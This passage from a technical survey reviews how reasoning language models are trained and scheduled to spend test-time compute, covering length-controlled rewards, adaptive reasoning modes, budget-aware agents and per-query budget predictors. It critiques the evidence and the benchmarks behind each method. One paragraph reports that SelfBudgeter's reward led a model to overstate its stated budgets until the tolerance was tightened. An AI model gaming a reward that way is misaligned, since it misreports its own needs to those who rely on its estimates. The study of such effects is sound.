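where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α at 0.0003, missing the target by 500 tokens costs 0.15. The reward makes no exception for easy queries, so the model, L1-Exact, learns to fill its allowance even when it could have finished sooner.

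A short second stage produces L1-Max, which treats the number as a ceiling. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

α · (n − L) + 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

A correct response that ends exactly at the ceiling earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more.

On mathematics, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the requested length, but overshoots and undershoots cancel in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18%, and 500 more training steps reduced it to 10%. Length control was weaker outside mathematics, with an average error of 41% on general-knowledge questions.

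Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of length. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than s1, an untrained method that cuts a model off or appends "Wait" to keep it going. Training for length control reduced accuracy little, if at all. L1-Exact scored about one point lower than the same model trained with a 4,000-token cap and no length instructions, and L1-Max matched that model.

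A number in the prompt may be thousands of tokens back by the time it matters. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, therefore insert a special token after each eighth of the budget to show how much remains. For a budget of B tokens, their reward is

0.7 · 1[correct] + 0.15 · 1[right format] + 0.15 · max(1 − γ · ((B − L)/B)², 0)

with γ at 1 for a response within budget and 16 for one over it. The length term falls to zero once a response runs 25% over. Using only half the budget costs less than 0.04, so the pressure to fill the allowance is mild.

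The token budget starts at 6,000 and drops in stages to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000. A final stage mixes all four budgets. After the first stage, 47% of MATH500 responses finished within 2,000 tokens. After the 2,000-token stage, 87% did, and accuracy under that limit had risen from 79.6% to 83.6%.

Across a range of budgets on MATH500 and AMC, a mathematics contest, BudgetThinker scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the original model and 5.7 points higher than ThinkPrune. The three scored about the same on AIME. The models had the same token cap in each comparison, but ThinkPrune used less of it than BudgetThinker did, so some of BudgetThinker's lead over ThinkPrune may come from extra compute.

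### Rewarding correct answers at several cut-offs

An operator may not know in advance when a response will have to stop. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train a model, AnytimeReasoner, to have a good answer ready whenever a program interrupts it. The prompt states no budget. During training, a program cuts each piece of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and has the model give a final answer from each partial text. The objective is to maximise

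Σⱼ Pⱼ · r(bⱼ)

where r(bⱼ) is the accuracy of the answers at cut-off bⱼ and Pⱼ is the importance of that cut-off. The final answers are at most 128 tokens long, so the extra scoring is cheap. The whole procedure added less than 10% to the compute for ordinary GRPO training.

Budget-relative policy optimisation (BRPO) uses these scores to decide which parts of a response deserve credit. The weight on a token is R − V. R adds up Pⱼ · r(bⱼ) over the cut-offs still to come. V is a baseline:

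V = ((j − 1)/m) · V₁ + ((m − j + 1)/m) · V₂

Here j is the index of the next cut-off and m is the total number of cut-offs. V₁ is a prediction from the response's own earlier scores, with recent ones weighted most, and V₂ is the average of R over all responses to the query. V depends on V₂ early in a response, when the response has few scores of its own, and mainly on V₁ later.

Suppose half the responses to a query reach the right answer between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and keep it, while the other half never reach it. For a successful response, all four cut-offs count equally, and each earlier score counts half as much as the one after it.

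| Tokens | Score at the end of the stretch | R | V | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The tokens in which the model reaches the answer get the most credit, and the last 2,000 tokens get almost none. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would give every token in the response a weight of 0.5, including those written long after the model reached the answer.

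Qi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens (%) | Average accuracy over 32 cut-offs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| BRPO, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 52.7 | 44.9 |
| BRPO, reasoning rewarded equally at all four cut-offs | 52.5 | 46.0 |

Only 1.1 points of the 3.0-point gain over GRPO in the last column come from rewarding the reasoning at earlier cut-offs. The other 1.9 points come from the better baseline and from training the final-answer step separately. Both BRPO versions train that step on partial reasoning.

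An interruptible model suits an operator who allocates compute in stages. The operator can stop every query at 2,000 tokens, inspect the answers, and continue only some of the queries without regenerating their first 2,000 tokens.

### Choosing whether to reason at all

A reasoning model normally writes a long chain of reasoning and then a short solution. A program can make it skip the reasoning by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker as the first token of the response. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AdaptThink* with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH500. Skipping the reasoning was about as accurate as including it on Levels 1 to 3, and slightly more accurate on Level 1. It also used far fewer tokens. They then trained models to choose whether to reason.

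AdaptThink swaps the objective and the constraint of IBPO. Yu and colleagues maximise accuracy subject to a cap on the share of long responses. AdaptThink instead aims to

maximise P(no reasoning) subject to accuracy ≥ the original model's accuracy

Zhang and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty and rescale it, so that a response y to query x gets the weight

A(x, y) = δ · 1[no reasoning] + 1[correct] − r̄_ref(x)

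where r̄_ref(x) is the original model's accuracy on the query and δ is a small bonus, 0.05 in the main experiments. Reasoning wins on average only if it raises accuracy by more than δ. Both methods therefore favour long responses on queries whose margin exceeds a threshold. IBPO's designer fixes the share of long responses, whereas AdaptThink's designer fixes the threshold.

AdaptThink also gives its bonus for skipping the reasoning to wrong answers. On a query that the model would fail either way, skipping the reasoning earns δ more reward, so AdaptThink directly trains the model to use less compute on such queries, which IBPO does not do.

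But a fixed δ doesn't enforce the constraint. With δ at 0.05, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy over GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024 was 2.4 points above the original's, and its responses were 53% shorter on average. With δ at 0.1, accuracy was 0.5 points below the original's. A procedure that adjusted δ during training, as LACONIC adjusts its price, could trade any accuracy above the original's for even shorter responses.

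The bonus is also the same however many tokens a short answer saves. For the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, skipping the reasoning saved about 700 tokens on a GSM8K question and 9,900 on an AIME question. A bonus of 0.05 therefore rewards each saved token 14 times as much on GSM8K as on AIME, the same kind of mismatch as in Arora and Zanette's penalty.

### Collapse into one mode

A model that can answer in two ways may stop using one of them. As with IBPO, once a mode becomes rare, training produces little evidence that it might be better. AdaptThink has this problem from the start because the original model almost never skips its reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues ran plain GRPO, the model never learned to skip, and its MATH500 responses stayed at about 3,500 tokens or more.

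They address this by forcing the first token during training. Of the 16 responses to each query, about eight begin with the end-of-reasoning marker and the rest with a common opening word such as "Alright". This ensures that both modes are sampled, however rarely the model would choose one of them, whereas IBPO has no such safeguard. The update uses importance sampling to correct for the difference between the forced probabilities and the model's own.

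*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) traces a different collapse to the arithmetic of GRPO. Its model begins every response with one of two control tokens, for either a short answer or long reasoning. It first learns both styles by imitating paired examples from a reasoning model and a conventional one. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer 1 − γ, and a wrong answer −1.

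GRPO averages the learning signal over all the tokens in a response. The control token, which selects the short or long mode, therefore gets only 1/(T + 1) of the weight in a response with T tokens after it. A 5,000-token response gives its control token a tenth of the weight that a 500-token response does, so successful short responses reinforce their mode faster than successful long ones. Within 120 updates, fewer than ten of the 1,024 responses in a batch were long, and the model was giving short answers to easy and hard queries alike.

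Fang and colleagues separate the two signals:

α · (signal for the control token) + (1/T) · Σ (signals for the other tokens)

Fixing α at 1/1,000 gives the choice of mode the same weight regardless of response length. At this setting, the share of long responses first rose because they were more accurate, then fell as the short answers improved. With α set to 0.5, the model settled its choices too early. It assigned queries to long reasoning because its short answers were still poor, before training could improve them.

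The Thinkless reward treats hopeless queries differently from AdaptThink's. If the long mode is right with probability p₊ and the short mode with probability p₀, long reasoning earns more on average when

p₊ − p₀ > γ · p₊ / 2

When both probabilities are near zero, the threshold is also near zero, and there is almost no penalty for long reasoning. This may be why Thinkless used long reasoning on every AIME question, although it answered only 27% correctly. AdaptThink's model of the same size skipped reasoning on 40% of the AIME questions.

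Collapse can also happen when the choice of length is continuous. In *Hierarchical Budget Policy Optimization for Adaptive Reasoning*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward that falls as a correct response gets longer. The model learned to write short responses to everything, averaging 478 tokens on MATH500. Its accuracy there was 77.6%, compared with 86.2% for a model trained with a reward that ignores length.

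Their method, HBPO, divides the 16 responses to each query into four groups. Each response begins with a sentence promising an answer within 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 2,560 tokens, depending on its group. A correct response of length L in a group with budget b earns

β · cos(πb / 2L_max) if L ≤ b

β · cos(πL / 2L_max) − α · |L − b| if L > b

where L_max is the longest response that training allows, β sets the scale and α penalises overruns. Wrong answers earn nothing. With L_max at 4,096 and β at 1, a correct 500-token response earns 0.98 in the smallest group and 0.56 in the largest. Short successes therefore pay best under small budgets, but a response that needs 2,500 tokens still has a group where it incurs no overrun penalty. The training weights combine a comparison with all 16 responses and a comparison between the group's average reward and the most it could have earned.

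In the main tests, the prompt states no budget and the model chooses its own response length. Starting from DeepScaleR-1.5B, HBPO kept average accuracy over four benchmarks at 63.7% and cut tokens from 4,744 to 2,364. Training under the same cap with a reward that ignores length gave 61.5% accuracy with 2,437 tokens. Most of the 2.2-point difference comes from AIME 2025, where HBPO's lead is two problems out of 30.

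### Whether length follows difficulty

All three methods use more tokens on harder benchmarks, but so did the models they started from. The table shows how training changed token use on easier and harder benchmarks. The AdaptThink and Thinkless rows use AIME 2024, while the other rows use AIME 2025. The L1-Max figures come from Lyu and colleagues.

| Method and starting model | MATH500 tokens, before and after | AIME tokens, before and after | AIME ÷ MATH500, before and after |
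|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, DeepSeek 1.5B | 4,887 → 1,782 | 12,073 → 6,679 | 2.5 → 3.7 |
| AdaptThink, DeepSeek 7B | 3,674 → 1,875 | 10,306 → 8,599 | 2.8 → 4.6 |
| Thinkless, DeepSeek 1.5B | 5,675 → 2,555 | 18,063 → 7,099 | 3.2 → 2.8 |
| HBPO, DeepSeek 1.5B | 4,696 → 2,147 | 15,651 → 5,606 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| HBPO, DeepScaleR 1.5B | 2,938 → 1,818 | 9,023 → 3,988 | 3.1 → 2.2 |
| L1-Max, DeepScaleR 1.5B | 2,938 → 3,260 | 9,023 → 3,163 | 3.1 → 1.0 |

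Lyu and colleagues present HBPO's ratio of 2.2 as adaptation that emerged from training, in contrast to L1-Max's nearly constant length. But the starting model's ratio was already 3.1, so HBPO preserved some of the existing variation rather than creating it. The L1-Max figure is also uncertain, since L1-Max used only 1,912 tokens on MATH problems in the LACONIC experiments.

AdaptThink has better evidence, because its choices can be set against the benefit of reasoning in the original models.

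| Model and benchmark | Accuracy gain from reasoning, before training (points) | Queries answered with reasoning, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 9.2 | 13 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 13.4 | 23 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.4 | 60 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 9.6 | 23 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 29.3 | 94 |

Within each model, the share of queries with reasoning rises with the margin. The larger model's margins differ more, and its share of queries with reasoning also varies more. These figures are averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether the model picks the right queries within a benchmark.

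Part of AdaptThink's gain comes from better answers without reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model skipped reasoning on 99.6% of GSM8K questions and scored 91.0%, compared with 85.1% for the original model when it skipped reasoning on every question. Allocation can't explain this difference because the trained model made the same choice on almost every question.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a method similar to IBPO. It sampled responses in both modes, kept the correct ones from whichever mode was more accurate on each query, and fine-tuned the model on them. With the smaller model, this lowered average accuracy by 5.1 points and shortened responses by only 3%. This suggests that imitating good choices is not enough by itself, though the result doesn't directly apply to IBPO, which also has a cap and draws new samples as the model changes.

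### Comparisons at equal compute

Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with majority voting at equal numbers of generated tokens. Longer responses were almost always more accurate than votes over shorter ones, although voting still added more than 10 points in some cases. The comparison did not test allocation across queries or include adaptive stopping.

The main experiments on AdaptThink, Thinkless and HBPO do not compare them with voting, but a rough comparison is possible for AdaptThink. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% on MATH500 without reasoning, using 658 tokens per response. A vote over three such responses would use about 1,970 tokens, slightly more than AdaptThink's 1,782, and would have to raise the score by nearly 15 points to match AdaptThink's 82.0%. In Mirzaei's experiments, a different model of the same size gained only 10.8 points from a vote that used about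 eight times the tokens of one sample. AdaptThink would therefore probably beat a plain vote from the original model, but this would not show whether the advantage came from better allocation or better answers.

Fang and colleagues compared Thinkless with a random router, which sends about half the queries to a reasoning model and the rest to a conventional one. Thinkless scored 5.8 points higher on MATH500 with 17% fewer tokens, and 12.7 points higher on AIME with 12% fewer. It used long reasoning on every AIME question, so none of its lead there can come from choosing between modes.

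### Budgets that span many turns

An agent works through a task in many turns, calling tools and reading the results, so it has to divide one budget among its steps. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to do this. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They trained separate models for limits on tokens, tool calls and turns, and varied the budget between episodes. At every turn, the prompt included the total and remaining budget.

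Even when told it had a budget of 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of tasks within that budget. Lamb and colleagues then compared rewards that differ mainly in how they treat exceeding the budget. In the table, a success scores 1 before any deduction, and the last column shows how far each reward fell short, on average, of the best one at each budget.

| Reward | Treatment of an episode that exceeds its budget | Average shortfall in tasks completed within budget (points) |
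|---|---|---|
| Dual | Loses a learned amount for overspending, plus up to 0.5 in proportion to the excess | 2.9 |
| Gate | Earns 0 | 3.3 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Loses an amount that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 | 3.8 |
| Gate-Neg | Earns −1 | 6.0 |
| Trunc | Stops at the limit | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | Loses up to 0.5 in proportion to the excess | 14.0 |

Linear-Mag resembles LACONIC's clipped penalty with a fixed coefficient. A success that uses twice its budget still receives a reward of 0.5, more than any failure, so training still rewards overspending. That may be acceptable if the budget is an average, but not if it is a limit on each episode. Dual learns a separate penalty coefficient for each budget, because a single pooled constraint would let the agent overspend on tight budgets and offset it by underspending on generous ones.

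Gate did better than Trunc, although both reward only success within the budget. Gate lets a training episode run past the limit, so the model can learn from the actions that led it over. In general, Gate-Neg stayed within the budget most often, but it completed fewer tasks, perhaps because the agent became too cautious near the limit.

The trained agents changed how many tool calls they made per turn as well as when they stopped. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per turn when they had 10 turns available and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per turn at either budget. Spending also rose with task difficulty, and much of the improvement carried over to budgets and tasks outside the training set.

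Most comparisons used a single training run, so the 0.4-point difference between Dual and Gate does not establish which is better. No reward produced perfect compliance with the budget, so enforcing a strict budget still requires a program that stops the agent.

### Effort settings in released models

Some developers have applied these methods to models they release. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), from the South Korean company Naver, describes about 300 training steps with L1's exact-length reward followed by about 100 with its maximum-length reward, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Lamb and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K3, a 2026 model, trained a separate expert for each effort level with a step-shaped penalty like Gate-Neg's, then combined the experts through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. Google's Gemini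 2.5 let users set a thinking budget, as Qi and colleagues note, but the presence of such a control does not show how a company trained the model to respond to it. The Naver and Kimi methods are therefore weak evidence about the effort settings of the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

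## Predicting each query's budget before answering

A program can estimate how much compute each query needs before the model starts writing, instead of letting the model decide the length of each response. It can then divide the whole budget in advance and run all the responses in parallel. The estimate must come from the query's text, and it should predict how much extra compute would help, which is different from how hard the query is or how long its answer will be.

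### The gain from one more sample

*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes an early allocator of this kind. Before a language model produces any text, it computes a long list of internal numbers from the query, called a hidden state. For programming problems, Damani and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the hidden state how much each additional sample would help. For mathematics, they fine-tuned the language model itself to predict this. If responses are simply right or wrong, the predictor only needs to estimate p, the chance that one sample is right. The pass@k formula then gives the expected gain from one more sample, after m samples, as p·(1 − p)ᵐ. In the mathematics experiment, the training targets for p came from 128 responses to each query.

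A greedy algorithm then gives each sample in the budget to the query with the largest predicted gain. This works well with a reliable checker. Damani and colleagues had one for code (unit tests) and for mathematics (an answer key), so their results in those two domains are for pass@k. An operator without a checker could not expect the same savings from a majority vote.

On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model using the allocator matched uniform sampling with 25% to 50% fewer samples once the budget reached eight per query. The allocator helped little at smaller budgets. On code, the greedy version did worse than uniform sampling at large budgets. The model failed every attempt on half of the programming problems, and small prediction errors on those problems wasted many samples. Suppose the predictor gives a 1% chance of success to a problem that the model cannot solve. On another problem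 with a 50% chance per sample, the seventh sample adds 0.5⁷, or 0.0078, to the chance of solving it. The greedy program would spend 25 samples on the unsolvable problem before drawing that seventh sample.

Damani and colleagues avoided this with a coarser rule. They sorted queries into bins by predicted success, which put impossible problems in the same bin as nearly impossible ones, and gave every query in a bin the same number of samples. This rule beat uniform sampling on code at every budget.

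The predictors correctly classified queries as easier or harder than the median 84% of the time on mathematics and 74% on code, so a query's text does contain some information about its difficulty. Easy and medium queries got most of the samples when the budget was small, and hard queries got most when it was large.

### Imitating the best allocation

Zhai and colleagues designed their allocator for voting. They call the procedure solve-then-learn, and it has three steps:

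1. Collect 48 responses to each question and estimate the accuracy of votes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples.
2. Search for the price λ that meets the budget, and record the best number of samples for each question at that price.
3. Train a classifier to predict this number from 16 cheap features, such as the word count, the presence of a fraction and an uncertainty estimate from one model call.

The classifier adds up the outputs of a set of small decision trees to make a prediction. It learns from labelled examples, so *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* uses no reinforcement learning, despite its title.

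With an average cap of three samples on 200 MATH questions, the classifier scored 0.575 with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.534 for random mixing and 0.517 for fixed allocation. Random mixing is the fairer comparison because fixed allocation left a third of the budget unused. A rule of thumb that gave longer questions more samples did slightly worse than random mixing.

The classifier's 4.1-point lead over random mixing would probably shrink on new questions. Zhai and colleagues trained it on 80% of the 200 questions but appear to have scored it on all of them. Scores on the 40 test questions alone would vary by several points from one random split to the next, but the reported scores vary by only about 0.001.

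A rough calculation can estimate the results for the two groups separately. Decision trees of this kind can usually fit 160 examples almost perfectly. If they did, the reported 93.3% agreement with the best allocation implies about 67% agreement on the 40 unseen questions, less than the 69% from always predicting one sample. By the same calculation, accuracy on unseen questions is about 0.53 with 1.6 samples, roughly one point above random mixing. For the other two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, the implied agreement at this budget is also lower than from always predicting one sample.

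A separate comparison of classifiers does use held-out data. In it, the trees' predictions match the best allocation 82% of the time, compared with 75% for a classifier that always predicts one sample. But the dataset contains each question nine times, once for every combination of three models and three budgets, so a random split almost always puts copies of a test question into the training set.

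It is also unclear whether Zhai and colleagues' classifier could run on new queries. Their analysis of which features mattered includes the model's accuracy with a single sample, which is not among the 16 features they list. Calculating that accuracy requires the correct answer, which would not be available for a new query.

The best allocations at a cap of three, which the classifier may not have learned to predict, gave one DeepSeek-V3 sample to 69% of the MATH questions and sixteen to 7%. Most of the extra samples went to questions of medium difficulty. In one group of these questions, accuracy rose from about 0.35 with one sample to about 0.9 with a vote over sixteen.

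These allocations are noisy, however. Each estimate for sixteen samples is based on three votes, so it can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The search also assigned two samples to 6% of the questions, although voting over two samples is never better than taking one. Those assignments probably reflect chance differences in the estimates, and a classifier that imitates the allocations learns this noise too.

### Predicting length and skipping long queries

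Wan and colleagues used their shifted-surge model to build CLEAR, a system that sets a token limit for each query or skips it. CLEAR needs an estimate of τ, the number of tokens a query requires before extra tokens start to help. As this estimate, it uses the logarithm of the answering model's solution length, which a separate text model with 86 million parameters predicts from the query. The price search then sets the limits. The answering model needs no further training.

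The main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-7B on four streams of 500 problems from MATH500, AIME and three other sources. The streams were balanced, mostly easy, mostly hard, or U-shaped, with problems concentrated at both extremes of difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent when the budget averages 256 tokens per query.

| Allocation | Balanced | Mostly easy | Mostly hard | U-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
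| Equal limits | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Proportional to predicted length | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Shortest predicted solutions only | 14.2 | 32.8 | 6.0 | 18.4 |
| CLEAR | 14.6 | 33.0 | 6.2 | 18.6 |
| Shortest true solutions only | 19.0 | 42.2 | 9.6 | 26.4 |

The model's solutions to MATH500 problems averaged about 1,070 tokens, so an equal limit of 256 tokens per query cut off most responses before they reached an answer. Limits proportional to predicted length did worse, because they took tokens from queries whose short solutions could have finished and gave them to queries whose long solutions still could not. Skipping the queries with long predicted solutions produced nearly all of CLEAR's gain. A simple rule that keeps the queries with the shortest predicted solutions came within 0.4 points of CLEAR on every stream, so the price formula added little at this budget.

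At 1,024 tokens per query, CLEAR's lead over equal limits was only 1.4 to 2.0 points, too small to confirm with 500 problems. The larger Qwen3-30B gained 0.6 to 2.4 points at that budget. At 4,096 tokens, limits proportional to predicted length beat CLEAR on all four streams. CLEAR is therefore useful mainly when the budget is too small for a complete response to every query and the operator is willing to leave many queries unanswered.

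The length predictor may also have had an unfair advantage. Wan and colleagues report that its training data included 12,500 MATH problems, the size of the MATH training and test sets combined. If that figure is accurate, the predictor trained on the MATH500 problems that later appeared in the streams.

The mathematics experiments don't include a comparison with majority voting, which would be impractical at 256 tokens per query because that budget doesn't cover one full sample. A better untrained baseline would generate all the responses in parallel and return unused tokens from finished responses to a shared pool. This would reveal which queries are short as their responses finish. In a test on code, where each problem got four attempts and an average of 4,096 tokens, CLEAR raised accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, from 36.8% to 43.1%. As in the mathematics experiments,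 the baseline used equal limits.

### A budget written by the answering model

The answering model can also predict the budget itself. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to write a token budget and then a solution that roughly fits it. A user can see the budget before the solution begins, or set a different one.

The model first learned the format from 3,630 of its own and DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions, each labelled with its true length. Training then continued with GRPO. Suppose the model states a budget of b tokens and writes a correct response of length ℓ. If ℓ misses b by more than a fraction α, the response earns 0.5. Otherwise it earns

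0.5 + 0.25 · (1 + cos(π · |ℓ − (1 − α)b| / (2αb)))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when ℓ = (1 − α)b. Wrong responses earn between −0.5 and 0. The reward also drops by 0.4 if b exceeds the length of a correct response from the original model.

This formula rewarded the model for overstating its budget. With α at 0.5, a correct response of 1,000 tokens earns 0.75 under a stated budget of 1,000 and 1.00 under a stated budget of 2,000, if 2,000 incurs no penalty. The stated budgets grew late in training when α was fixed and loose. Li and colleagues corrected this by steadily lowering α from 6.0 to 0.1, so that the stated budget had to approach the true length.

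The next table separates the budget terms from the rest of the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each entry gives the accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.1 / 2,865 | 74.9 / 5,327 | 22.2 / 14,444 |
| Format and correctness only | 84.6 / 1,258 | 76.3 / 3,123 | 20.0 / 11,095 |
| Full SelfBudgeter reward | 84.1 / 1,232 | 78.5 / 2,327 | 21.1 / 4,288 |

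On GSM8K, training for format and correctness alone produced all of the accuracy gain and nearly all of the token savings. The budget terms made the largest difference on AIME, where they cut the average response by another 6,800 tokens with no visible loss of accuracy. As a result, AIME responses went from 2.7 times the length of MATH500 responses to 1.8 times. The model used far fewer tokens overall, but it spread them more evenly across easy and hard problems.

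This training doesn't fix the total budget for a group of queries. An operator could have the model write only its budgets, add them up, and then reduce some budgets or skip some queries before generating the solutions. But a stated budget predicts a response's length, not its chance of success. The reward also conflicts with a shared budget because, among wrong responses, it is highest for those that exceed their stated budget by the full tolerance. Li and colleagues intended this to encourage deeper attempts, but a shared budget calls for shorter attempts at queries the model can't solve.

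### Several problems under one limit

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to divide a budget of 1,024 tokens among three problems, which appear in one prompt and must be answered in order. The model can give each problem one of several levels of effort, which differ in token use and chance of success. Choosing levels that fit the budget is a knapsack problem with one choice per problem, but the token use and rewards are unknown when the model chooses. It also can't recover tokens used on earlier problems.

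Before solving a problem, the model writes a tag that either predicts the solution's length (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or marks the problem to be skipped. It learns these tags by rejection-sampling fine-tuning on correct solutions labelled by their actual length. When every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, the training example is a skip tag. IBPO has no equivalent of the skip tag, because it learns nothing from queries without a correct response.

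Reinforcement learning then trains the model on sets of three problems. A program stops generation at 1,024 tokens, and the reward is the number of problems with a correct answer and an accurate cost tag. The update uses GRPO without dividing by response length or standard deviation.

Each test combined three problems, one each from GSM8K, MATH and AIME. In the hard order, the AIME problem comes first and can use up the budget before the model reaches the easy ones. The table shows how many of the three problems a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly on average in that order.

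| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning with cost tags | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, no tags | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with tags | 1.12 | 0.93 |

The tags slightly lowered the score at the budget used in training and raised it at a smaller budget the model had not seen. At 1,024 tokens, the model learned to save tokens for later problems just from being rewarded for correct answers under a shared limit. Explicit predictions seem to help it adapt when the limit changes.

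Better problem-solving, or more practice with three problems in one prompt, explains much of the gain more readily than better allocation does. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which should rarely matter, the fully trained model still answered an average of 1.13 problems correctly, compared with 0.64 for the original model. That difference of 0.49 is more than three-quarters of the difference at 1,024 tokens.

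The predicted level of token use matched the actual level 87% to 92% of the time. This figure overstates how well the model can predict how many tokens a problem needs, because the model also controls the length of its solution after writing the tag, and training rewards it for making the two agree. The test also mixes three benchmarks of very different difficulty, so a model could do well by recognising that a question resembles an AIME problem, without judging which of two AIME problems needs more tokens.

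Zhao and colleagues compare their method with prompting strategies and other models, but not with majority voting. Li and colleagues do not compare SelfBudgeter with majority voting either. An operator would also want to know how each trained model performs when it generates a few short samples per query and adaptive stopping determines the number.

### What an attempted answer adds

A budget predicted from the query's text alone will be similar for two queries that look alike, even when the model solves one reliably and the other only occasionally. The model's first answer provides more information. In *Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a small model answer first, and a controller then decides whether to call a larger one. The controller updates a probability that the answer is reliable, using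 checks such as format rules and unit tests along with softer signals such as agreement between samples. A policy trained by reinforcement learning uses this probability to share a budget over a sequence of 500 queries without seeing the later ones.

With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the full controller scored 52.7% on MATH and 92.4% on GSM8K. Random choices on the same budget scored 49.4% and 88.9%, and a supervised predictor of failure with a simple threshold scored 52.1% and 91.2%. Most of the improvement over random choices therefore came from examining the low-compute answer. The full controller's further gains of 0.6 and 1.2 points over the predictor are too small to establish with 500 queries.

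Votes provide similar evidence, since agreement among sampled answers shows how the model behaves on that query. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) combines votes with confidence scores and stops sampling when one answer becomes probable enough. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 points of full self-consistency. No published work compares any of the predictors above with such a rule at equal compute.

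*Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same signal without voting. A small network takes the model's internal representation of the question and predicts the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely they would spread. The system then draws a number of samples proportional to the predicted entropy, from one up to a maximum. But entropy is also high when the model is guessing, and more votes may not help on those queries.

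Predicting each query's budget lets a program fix the total compute and draw all the samples at once, which a stopping rule cannot do. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* is a compromise. It draws two samples for every question, measures their disagreement, and divides the rest of a fixed budget in one pass.

An operator can use both sources of evidence. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) mentions a stopping rule that starts from an estimate of difficulty based on past responses to similar queries, then updates it with the votes. A case with two possible answers shows how much such an estimate could save. If the model gives its more common answer with a known probability p, and the leading answer is d votes ahead, the odds that the leader is the more common one are

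(p / (1 − p))ᵈ

When p is 0.95, two matching votes give a 99.7% probability that the leading answer is the more common one, whereas Adaptive-Consistency would require four matching votes to stop. When p is 0.6, the leading answer must be eight votes ahead for that probability to pass 95%. The saving depends on estimating p accurately. If the predicted p is 0.95 but the true p is 0.6, stopping after two matching votes returns the less common answer 31% of the time.

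## One long answer or many short ones

An allocation policy decides how much compute each query gets, and the extra compute can go toward either a longer response or more votes. Most trained allocators use it for longer responses. IBPO is a partial exception, since each of its long responses is a small vote. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes the two uses as complementary, but experiments at matched budgets conflict on which is better. Continued reasoning beat voting by 47 points in one experiment and lost to it by 22 in another. Much of the difference comes from how long the experimenters let each sample run.

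### Skipping the reasoning and voting

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) made a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model go straight to its solution by filling in its thinking section with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished. At about 700 tokens per response, the model scored 51.3% on the AMC contest this way, compared with 28.9% when it reasoned as usual and was cut off at the same limit. At around 3,500 tokens, a single response scored higher with reasoning.

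The table shows what happened when they drew many samples, with the same token limit for each sample in both modes.

| Benchmark and limit per sample | pass@k with reasoning (%) | pass@k without (%) | Majority vote with reasoning (%) | Majority vote without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 tokens | 73.3 | 77.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 tokens | 40.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 tokens | 92.5 | 95.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

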